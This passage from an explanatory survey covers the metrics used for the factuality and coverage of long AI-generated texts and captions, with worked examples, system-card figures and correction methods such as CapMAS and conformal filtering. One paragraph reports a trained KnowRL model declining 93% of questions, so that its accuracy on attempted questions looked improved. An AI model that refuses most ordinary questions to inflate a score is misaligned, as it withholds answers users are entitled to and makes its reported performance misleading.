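| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.311 |

Changing K shifts the untrained model's score by 0.11 for the same answers, while the largest gap between two models in any column is 0.05. The models' order stays the same here, so using a median for K is tolerable within one comparison. But F1@K scores from different papers are hardly comparable unless they use the same K.

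Even small changes in K can affect a conclusion. With K fixed at 20 and irrelevant claims discarded, FactGRPO's biographies scored 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, a statistically significant gain. Adding one more model to the pool would have raised K to 23, and the gain would no longer have been significant. Amatya and colleagues therefore kept K fixed.

### Declined and empty answers

Factuality is undefined for a text with no claims, because the fraction becomes 0 ÷ 0, so evaluators have to choose a rule for scoring such texts. Suppose a model answers five of ten questions with a factuality of 0.80 and declines the other five. Its average is 0.80 if the evaluator leaves out the declined questions, 0.40 if they count as zero, and 0.90 if they count as perfect because they contain nothing false.

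The treatment of empty answers can change factuality a lot. On general instructions, FAITH's factuality was 0.101 with empty answers counted as zero and 0.781 without them. The ratio of these figures implies that only about 13% of its answers, or roughly 32 out of 248, contained any claim. The lower figure was by far the lowest in the comparison, while the higher one would probably have been the highest. F1@K is low either way. It was 0.012 with the empty answers and would be only about 0.09 without them, because one-word answers fall far short of the target of 19 supported claims.

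Excluding refusals from the score can also make a model seem to improve when it answers almost nothing. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 short questions and, following its developers' rule, counted only attempted questions. Accuracy rose from 2.00% before training to 5.71% after. But the original model refused 10.2% of the questions and answered nine correctly, while the trained model refused 93.0% and answered two correctly.

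Counting refusals as ordinary failures has the opposite fault, since a model scores no better for declining than for answering wrongly. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

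A scoring rule can instead set an explicit penalty for errors. KnowRL's training gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so it beats declining only if p is above two thirds, a much higher threshold than the 0.35 in the caption example.

The term "hallucination rate" can leave the same choice of denominator unclear. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Both figures can be true because the hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those and declined the rest, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined 6%. The results would be much harder to misread if they were reported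 as the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, which add up to 100%.

### Curves over thresholds

Many systems attach a confidence level to each claim and delete or rewrite the claims below a threshold. Such a system has an operating point for every threshold, and a single score describes only one of them. Suppose the model in the running example can rank its 20 claims by confidence:

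| Threshold | Claims kept | True claims | Risk | Retention | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 14 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Risk is the share of the remaining claims that are false. F1 is highest with no deletions, because two of the five least certain claims (40%) are true, which is above the break-even point of 35%. A reader who accepts at most 10% false claims would choose the threshold of 0.80.

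A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, which here means retention, the share of the draft that remains. The area under the curve summarises how well the system's confidence separates true claims from false ones, and a lower area is better. For the table, the area is about 0.11 if risk is taken to be zero below a retention of 0.25. If confidence were no better than chance, risk would stay at about 0.30 at every level of retention, and the area would also be about 0.30. A perfect ranking, with all 14 true claims first, would give an area of 0.05.

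Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use such curves for a system that makes uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them. Counting claims would miss the lost detail, so they measure how much each claim narrows down the possibilities:

**information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) ÷ log(all people)**

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore contains 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Retention is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the draft. It can exceed 100% because a rewrite sometimes adds information.

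Areas can be compared only over the same range of retention. Goren and colleagues calculate each area over the range that two methods share, so on GPT-5.2's biographies the same system has an area (multiplied by 100) of 7.49 in one comparison and 3.47 in another. An area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so the system with the lower area may be worse at the threshold a reader needs. Like retention, the curve does not measure what the draft left out, so a caption with a single true claim has an area of zero.

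Using a curve with a fixed error limit requires choosing the threshold before seeing the new texts. Goren and colleagues choose it using a calibration set of prompts. For each claim in the model's answers, a program finds the lowest threshold at which the surviving version is correct. This is 0 if the original claim was correct. With an error limit of 10%, the program then chooses a threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the risk on new prompts of the same kind is at most slightly above the limit. In repeated tests the average risk was close to the target, but single runs varied. The calibration sets were small, with about 55 biography prompts or 23 from LongFact.

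### What the laboratories report

Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside factuality scores. AI companies' system cards for new models only sometimes include them. Claim counts can change how readers interpret an error rate. In 2025, Candid.Technology reported OpenAI's finding that its o3 model hallucinated twice as often as the older o1. But o3 also made more claims overall, so it produced more correct claims as well as more false ones.

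OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one of the fuller reports. A language model with web access checked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT, and people agreed with its judgments on 75% of the claims. The first three columns below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
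| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer false claims than the models they replaced, but also fewer true ones. For gpt-5-thinking, the trade looks good, with about 0.8 fewer false claims per answer and 0.5 fewer true ones. For gpt-5-main, the drop was about 0.4 false claims and 0.9 true ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on the target number of true claims. If each model's averages are treated as one typical answer, gpt-5-main scores higher than GPT-4o on F1@6 (0.94 to 0.93) but lower on F1@8 (0.81 to 0.86).

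OpenAI's card gives less complete results on public benchmarks. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows an error rate of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking on the *FACTSCORE* biographies, but doesn't show the number of claims.

Error rates per claim and per answer can also change by different amounts. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than GPT-5.4's, but the chance of any mistake in an answer fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. The 23% presumably refers to a fall in errors, since a model that is already right more than 81% of the time can't be right 23% more often. If so, and if errors are independent, GPT-5.5's answers contained roughly a quarter more claims.

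Figures from different cards are hard to compare even for the same model. In the first card, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. In the card for GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine, the same model's rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. The first rate fell while the second rose, which could be due to different prompts, a different grader or a different way of extracting claims.

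OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again uses both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. Both rates fall if a model leaves out its least certain claims. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, the card also adjusts scores for length. A score falls by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and rises by the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The card reports the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the length, so a reader who disagrees with the adjustment can ignore it.

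OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps this adjustment for health but measures factual errors only per answer. It tests the model on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and records whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure shows how much information Astra's answers contained, so a shorter answer with the same error rate per claim would also look like an improvement.

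## Why does a more factual text usually cover less?

A more factual text usually covers less for two main reasons. A program that deletes false claims from a draft also deletes some true ones by mistake. And a writer who states the surest facts first can say more only by adding less certain ones. A better checker would prevent the mistaken deletions, but a writer who has run out of facts needs more knowledge.

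### Deleting true claims by mistake

Suppose a draft has T true claims and F false ones, and a filter keeps a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. Then:

**factuality after filtering = (t × T) ÷ (t × T + f × F)**

The draft starts with T ÷ F true claims for every false one, and filtering multiplies this ratio by t ÷ f. Factuality therefore rises whenever t is larger than f. Even a poor filter raises it, as long as it keeps a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. Coverage behaves differently. If each true claim matches a different expected detail, then:

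**coverage after filtering = t × coverage before filtering**

A filter that only deletes claims can't raise t above 1, so coverage falls unless it keeps every true claim. The table applies four filters to the running example, the caption with 14 true claims and 6 false ones about a photograph with 20 details.

| Filter | True claims left | False claims left | Factuality | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
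| None | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Deletes half the claims at random | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Rejects 5 false claims and 3 true ones | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Perfect | 14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The perfect filter raises factuality to 1.00 without reducing coverage. The imperfect filter lowers coverage by 0.15 because it deletes three true claims. It also lowers F1 slightly, since 38% of the claims it deletes are true, just above the break-even point of half the original F1.

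Real filters can do much worse. In Lee and colleagues' test with invented objects, the best method flagged 72% of the real objects when set to catch 95% of the invented ones. At those rates, filtering a caption with 14 real objects and 6 invented ones would leave about four real objects and almost no invented ones. Factuality would rise from 0.70 to about 0.93, but coverage would fall from 0.70 to about 0.20.

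Checkers for written text make the same kind of mistake. The rates in Amatya and colleagues' audit imply that VeriScore accepted only about 60% of the true claims in the untrained model's biographies and about 2% of the false ones. A program that deleted everything VeriScore rejected would leave biographies that are about 97% factual but missing about 40% of their true claims. This estimate is rough, like the earlier ones from that audit.

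A filter probably deletes true claims about unusual details more often than true claims about ordinary ones, because unusual details are harder to confirm. For example, it is more likely to remove the mention of a dog's red collar than the mention of the dog. If the evaluator weights facts by importance, the measured loss may be small, but it will be larger if the text is meant to record such details.

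Coverage can also end up higher than the formula predicts. When two true claims express the same detail, deleting one does not lower coverage. Under CaptionQA's rules, deleting a false claim can raise the score, because an unsettled question scores higher than a wrong answer. A filter that rarely rejects true claims could therefore improve both factuality and coverage on that test.

### Running out of sure facts

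Even after perfect filtering, the caption in the example covers only 14 of the 20 details. To cover the rest, the model has to add claims, and a new claim lowers expected factuality if it is less likely to be true than the average existing claim.

Suppose the model states its original 20 claims in the order of confidence shown in the earlier table of thresholds. As the caption grows from five claims to 20, coverage rises from 0.25 to 0.70 and factuality falls from 1.00 to 0.70.

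This result depends on the order of the claims. If the model stated the same claims in random order, expected factuality would be 0.70 at every length, so a longer caption would cover more without lowering it. Buckland and Gey (1994) showed that search engines likewise face an unavoidable trade-off between precision and recall whenever they do consistently better than picking documents at random. A good search finds many of the relevant documents early, which leaves fewer to find later. In *Recall‐precision trade‐off* (1989), Gordon and Kochen had also attributed the trade-off to this slowing supply of relevant documents. The trade-off is therefore partly a sign of competence, since it doesn't occur in a system that can't tell its good claims from its bad ones.

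### What happens as a biography gets longer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models show this pattern. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They then checked every claim with BAFE, their pipeline that searches Wikipedia first and then the web.

The factuality of the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. The researchers didn't measure coverage, but these figures allow a rough estimate of how much true content the extra words added. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many true claims as a 100-word one, and eight or nine times as many false ones. Cutting it back to 100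 words would raise its factuality by four percentage points but remove almost four fifths of its true claims.

Under the same assumption, factuality is about 90% for the second hundred words and about 89% for the last three hundred, so most of the decline happens early. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o wrote each length from scratch instead of extending a shorter version.

Zhao and colleagues considered three possible causes:

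- **Error propagation:** an early mistake leads to later ones.
- **Long context:** the model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written grows.
- **Facts exhaustion:** the model uses up its reliable knowledge and turns to details it is less sure of.

### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

One of their tests for error propagation looks at whether mistakes cluster. Let x(i) be 1 if the i-th claim in a biography is unsupported and 0 if it is supported, and let m be the average of these values. The autocorrelation at a distance of k claims is:

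**r(k) = Σ (x(i) − m) × (x(i + k) − m) ÷ Σ (x(i) − m)²**

An r(k) of 0 means that a mistake doesn't change the chance of an error k claims later. For GPT-4o, r(1) was about 0.1, and r(2) to r(8) were close to 0. With an overall error rate of 9%, an r(1) of 0.1 would mean that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after a mistake and 8% of the time after a correct claim. Some of this clustering may come from how the text is split into propositions, since one wrong word can make two neighbouring propositions false. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a similar result, and Llama-3.1-8B had a somewhat higher r(1) of 0.18.

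This is strong evidence against long chains of errors but weak evidence against a slow build-up. If the error rate rose steadily from 6% at the start of a biography to 12% at the end, the resulting autocorrelation would be below 0.01, too small to stand out in such a test.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

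| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted error barely affected the next sentence and did no measurable harm to the rest, although the continuations had slightly fewer claims, 58.6 on average instead of 60.4. The error was a false birthday, which few later sentences depend on, and a false profession might have done more damage.

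In the unaltered biographies, factuality drops by five points between the first sentence and the second, and then changes little. A typical opening sentence gives a person's nationality, profession and date of birth, which are probably the facts the model learned best.

### Is it the length or the lack of facts?

To test the effect of a long context, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts and scored only the second, a 200-word account of the person's career. The first part covered either early life or personal life and ran from 100 to 500 words. The career section's factuality was 92.50% after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. With personal life as the first part, factuality rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. The amount of preceding text made almost no difference, at least up to 500 words.

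To test facts exhaustion, they compared answers of equal length that differed in depth. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about the person's career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on the career, in opposite orders. Both conditions produced the same number of words on each topic, but only the first required the model to write 400 words about one topic without a break.

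Factuality was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For the pair of early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% with one topic to 85.4% with both. Across the three pairs of topics, the gain from switching topics was 2.3 to 2.9 points. Since the answers were equally long, length alone can't explain the gap. This is the main reason Zhao and colleagues consider facts exhaustion the primary cause, and it is good evidence that depth affects factuality.

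The evidence is still indirect, because the experiment doesn't measure which facts GPT-4o has learned. The checker could produce a similar pattern. Obscure details are harder to find on Wikipedia or in search results, so true ones may fail the check more often in a text that goes into depth. BAFE disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims, which is much larger than any of the differences in these experiments. If those disagreements are concentrated among obscure details, the real decline is smaller than the measured one.

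One of the paper's examples also fits exhaustion poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o falsely wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. In its 100-word biography, it had written that his term began in February 2010, so the model apparently had a better date available and failed to use it.

All the experiments on causes except the autocorrelation test used only GPT-4o. The researchers chose it partly because it follows length instructions well, and they note that the experiments may not work with models that don't.

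### Rare people and crowded questions

Two earlier findings from *FACTSCORE* fit the idea of limited knowledge. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factuality fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. A model has fewer facts it is sure of about an obscure person, so it presumably runs out of them sooner. PerplexityAI's factuality also halved between the most and least frequently mentioned people, even though it could look them up, so a search engine doesn't remove the problem. Rarely mentioned people probably also have shorter Wikipedia articles, in which case more of the true claims about them would count as unsupported.

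Min and colleagues also found that all three systems made more errors later in a biography. They suggested that facts that come early, such as nationality, appear more often in training text, or that early errors lead to later ones. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation.

In captions, the limit is what the model can make out in the picture. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, had three vision-language models describe 500 photographs and found that most invented objects appeared late in the caption. The researchers then left the models less to describe, either by cropping each image to about the central third or by putting two sentences of description into the prompt and asking for other details. In both tests, invented objects appeared earlier in the caption, and longer descriptions in the prompt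 made them appear earlier still. If length alone caused the errors, leaving less to describe shouldn't have changed where they appeared.

The models also tended to invent the same things repeatedly. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the invented objects appeared under more than one prompt. The guesses therefore seem to come more from the image and its associations, such as a kettle in a kitchen, than from the wording of a caption.

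Running out of facts can't explain every late error, because models sometimes get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics. The models answered each topic's questions both separately and combined into a single long question. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when the questions came separately.

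In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. This decline is less conclusive, because a language model wrote the questions from the articles and may have started with the most prominent facts. Correct answers also came in runs. The next answer was correct 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Such runs will occur even if one answer doesn't affect the next, because a model has learned some topics better than others. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, however, see them as evidence that errors and successes reinforce themselves.

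These results and those for GPT-4o don't necessarily conflict. The models here are small, and answering five separate requests at once may be harder for them than continuing a biography. For such models, a shorter text may be more factual partly because it is easier to write.

### When a better model improves both scores

All of this explains why the same system tends to lose factuality as it covers more. A different system may have learned more facts or be better at separating them from guesses, so it can score higher on both measures, as in most pairs of captioning models that Lee and colleagues compared. In Min and colleagues' automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factuality, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's 37. GPT-4 also declined fewer requests, so it didn't reach that factuality by avoiding people who are hard to write about.

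To examine this question, Jafari and colleagues divided the number of claims in an answer by the number of expected facts. A higher ratio means a wordier answer. The table shows their results for LongFact, where a list of expected facts has 7.4 entries on average.

| Model | Claims per expected fact | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
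| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision and came within two points of the highest recall. Gemini had the highest recall but the lowest precision, and it wrote by far the longest answers. The ratios imply about 38 claims per answer for GPT-4o-mini and 60 for Gemini. At their average precision, the documents would support roughly 15 of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 17 of Gemini's, so Gemini made over 20 more claims but only about two more supported ones. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is visible only for such very long answers.

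Without Gemini, one model is ahead on both scores in seven of the ten remaining pairs. The biographies show even less of a trade-off, with one model ahead on both precision and recall in 14 of the 15 pairs. In the remaining pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral differ by 0.2 points in recall. Knowing more about the people probably helps a model on both measures. However, the counts cover only six models, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

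Longer answers also don't guarantee higher coverage. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) tested models that answer questions from politically framed sources. Qwen2.5-72B gave the longest answers in its family but covered no more than the 7-billion-parameter version. A newer Llama model gave shorter answers than an older one (64 words versus 125) and stated 49% fewer facts, but its coverage was only 20% lower, so the omitted text evidently contained relatively little of what the evaluators were looking for.

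The same paper compares two Qwen models and finds that the newer one produced 11% fewer facts than the older one and had 30% lower coverage. The researchers attribute the larger drop in coverage to the newer model paraphrasing more, so that fewer of its facts matched the reference. Some apparent losses of coverage may therefore be failures to recognise the same information in different words.

Training can also change how quickly a model's errors increase with length. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports that longer captions generally contained more hallucinations, but that its training method slowed the increase considerably. The trained version of LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%, with comparable coverage.

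Comparisons between systems can mislead if they ignore length, because one system can look more faithful than another simply by writing less. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had one model answer 50 questions from the same documents with three prompts, which asked for one short sentence, an ordinary answer or a detailed one. The concise answers scored higher for faithfulness to the documents than the detailed ones. The order reversed after a statistical adjustment for length, but that reversal is hard to interpret because the prompts differed only in the length they asked for.

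### Theorems about hallucination and breadth

Theorists have proved a related trade-off for the full range of texts a model could write. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, treat a language as an infinite set of valid strings and count anything outside it as a hallucination. A learner sees valid examples and knows only that the language is one of a list of candidates. It achieves breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen. For most interesting lists, no generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can achieve breadth and also stop hallucinating. The difficulty is that valid examples also fit broader languages, so they never reveal that a guess is too broad. If the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as such, both goals become possible for every countable list. A follow-up, *On Characterizations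 for Language Generation* (2024), shows that the problem largely remains even if the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a weaker definition of breadth allows a generator to stop making errors and still cover half of the language by an averaged measure, though for some lists it must leave arbitrarily large gaps. Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct uncountable collections of languages for which no rate of hallucination raises breadth above a fixed limit. None of these theorems limits the coverage of a single text, because breadth concerns all possible outputs. A model could write a complete and accurate biography of Marie Curie and still lack breadth because there are other true sentences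 it can never produce.

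## How much detail do correction methods give up?

A program can correct a finished text by deleting doubtful claims or making them vaguer. Either way, it loses some true detail, because no checker perfectly separates true claims from false ones. The three methods below measure this loss as coverage of an image, the share of claims deleted, or the share of information retained, so their figures can't be compared directly.

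### Correcting a caption with CapMAS

Lee and colleagues designed CapMAS to work with any captioning model and without extra training:

1. A language model, usually LLaMA-3-8B, splits the caption into atomic propositions.
2. A vision-language model receives the image and a single proposition after the words "True or False?". A program reads the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" as its answer.
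3. The program turns these probabilities into a suspicion score and rejects the proposition if the score is above a threshold, π.
4. The language model receives the caption with the lists of accepted and rejected propositions, and removes the rejected content.

The checker judges each proposition separately because Lee and colleagues had found that a model detects invented objects better without the rest of the caption. The suspicion score is:

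**score = −log(max(p(True) − p(False), ε))**

Here ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined when "False" is at least as likely as "True", and gives such propositions a very high score. Lee and colleagues' paper prints min instead of max, evidently by mistake, because min would also give a very high score to propositions for which "True" is much more likely than "False". Jain and colleagues, who reused CapMAS in 2026, write the formula with max.

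A lower π makes the check stricter. The table shows the results when LLaVA-NeXT-7B checked its own captions. The second column assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1, and the last column combines the two scores.

| Threshold π | Lowest p(True) accepted | Factuality | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | – | 59.9 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 72.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
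| 0.5 | 0.80 | 76.9 | 43.7 | 55.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 76.8 | 40.0 | 52.6 |

The loosest setting raises factuality by 12.3 points and lowers coverage by only one. The next setting raises factuality by another 4.7 points and lowers coverage by another 3.2. The last lowers coverage by a further 3.7 points without improving factuality, which leaves the harmonic mean below that of the unedited captions. Since factuality didn't change, the propositions removed in this step were probably true about as often as the ones that stayed, or roughly 77% of the time, so the checker could apparently no longer detect the remaining errors.

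Two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and InternVL-Chat-V1.5, still gained 0.6 and 2.9 points of factuality from the last step, but lost 2.5 and 3.5 points of coverage. For all three models, the harmonic mean was highest at π = 1.0. Lee and colleagues don't report a looser setting, so the best threshold for this measure could be higher.

### Why a weaker checker can score higher

CapMAS can also use one model to check another's captions. Lee and colleagues tried three checkers on captions by GPT-4V, which was much stronger than any of them.

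| Checker | Factuality | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.1 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83.3 | 50.8 | 63.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 85.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 82.1 | 53.5 | 64.8 |

InternVL was the best captioning model of the three checkers, but its corrections gave the lowest factuality. Lee and colleagues explain that the weaker checkers rejected many details that GPT-4V had identified correctly. The remaining details are mostly easy to see, and GPT-4o, which graded the results, is probably more likely to accept such details. A developer who looked only at factuality would therefore choose LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the checker that lost the most detail.

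The choice of language model for splitting and rewriting mattered much less. Replacing LLaMA-3-8B with GPT-4 changed the scores of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's captions from 72.2 and 46.9 to 73.4 and 46.2. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the edited CapMAS captions at 93 to 94 out of 100, compared with 89 for human captions.

### Other ways to correct captions

Lee and colleagues compared CapMAS with methods that other researchers had tested mainly on short answers. VCD and OPERA lower the probability of suspicious words while the model is writing. VCD finds these words using a corrupted copy of the image, and OPERA finds them using a pattern in the model's attention. Volcano is a model trained to criticise and revise answers. SPARC also changes how the model generates text. The table shows the results with LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

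| Method | Factuality | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 52.8 | 34.3 |
| VCD | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| OPERA | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Volcano | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| SPARC | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| CapMAS | 63.4 | 33.1 |

VCD had the opposite of its intended effect, lowering factuality by 8.2 points and raising coverage by 5.0. Volcano was the only method that raised both scores, although its gain in factuality was under one point. Lee and colleagues also tested two other methods, LURE and LRV, with a different captioning model, MiniGPT-4, so those results aren't comparable with these.

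Asking GPT-4V to revise its own captions lowered both factuality and coverage. Lee and colleagues told it to compare each caption with the image, correct any errors, and improve the clarity and completeness. Factuality fell from 77.1 to 72.3 after one revision and 69.8 after three, while coverage fell from 53.5 to 50.4 and then 49.7. The request for completeness may have led GPT-4V to add doubtful details. The model also had the whole caption in its context during each revision, which CapMAS avoids.

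These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Jain and colleagues ran a more recent test on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CapMAS raised factuality from 78.8% to 84.7%, while coverage stayed at 60.0%. The average caption shrank from 348 words to 190, and the time per image rose from 9 seconds to 115.

The correction may have removed detail even though the result appears to show no loss, because the comparison doesn't isolate the editing. CapMAS started from five merged captions and the baseline was a single caption, so merging may have added the detail that editing then removed. (Lee and colleagues merged five captions for the unedited baseline as well.) Coverage also hardly varied in Jain and colleagues' experiments, staying between 59.5% and 60.2% for every method while average caption length ranged from 115 to 348 words. They take this as evidence that the longer captions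 were padded, but the test may also be too insensitive to register the lost details.

Even the gain in factuality is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Jain and colleagues report a factuality of 76.6% for final CapMAS captions of the same images, lower than the baseline's 78.8%.

The paper proposes training the captioning model so that its captions need no editing. The training rewards internal representations that distinguish an image from others. The trained model reached 84.9% factuality and 59.9% coverage, essentially the same scores as CapMAS, and took about 6 seconds per image, a twentieth of the time CapMAS needs.

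### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

With CapMAS, a user can't know in advance how many errors a given threshold will leave. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto present a method that sets its threshold so that an edited answer has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no false claims, where the user chooses α.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already checked:

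1. A language model answers n prompts, splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People mark every claim as correct or incorrect.
3. For each answer, a program finds the confidence of the most confident false claim. Deleting everything up to that level would make the answer fully correct.
4. The program sorts these n values and picks the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
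5. In a new answer, the program deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and a language model turns the rest into prose.

Suppose people have checked nine answers, and the most confident false claims in them have these scores:

**0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90**

The 0 stands for an answer without false claims. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the value at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. At that threshold, eight of the nine answers would be fully correct, and the ninth would still contain the false claim with confidence 0.90.

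If a new answer comes from the same process as the other nine, the score of its most confident false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than 0.70, so the program deletes the claim. The edited answer therefore has an 80% probability of being fully correct. With α = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.90. With an α below 0.1, the threshold would be the tenth value, but there are only nine, so the program would have to delete everything unless the calibration set were larger.

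The proof holds even if the confidence scores are random. But poor scores make the text less detailed, because the program has to delete many true claims to catch the false ones.

### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked all the claims themselves. Their best confidence score was a count of how many of five additional GPT-4 answers supported the claim. The figures below are approximate.

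| Prompts | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *FACTSCORE* biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Biographies lose so much because a single error makes the whole answer count as incorrect. If errors are independent, a biography of 15 claims that are each 90% likely to be true has only a 21% chance of being free of errors. For eight claims to have an 80% chance of all being true, each must be about 97% likely to be true. Requiring an 80% chance of no errors is thus much stricter than requiring 80% factuality, which allows one false claim in five. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker goal for biographies, that at least 70% of the remaining claims should be true. They kept more claims this way, but describe the gain as small.

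Some biographies lose much more detail than others. The edited biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy still describes his career, but no longer includes his date of birth or award nominations. GPT-4's draft about the name John Estes listed four people, and the edited version kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. For an athlete called Luis Guillermo Rivera, the program deleted everything and the final answer was a recommendation to use a search engine, but an empty answer like this still counts as correct.

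### What the guarantee does not cover

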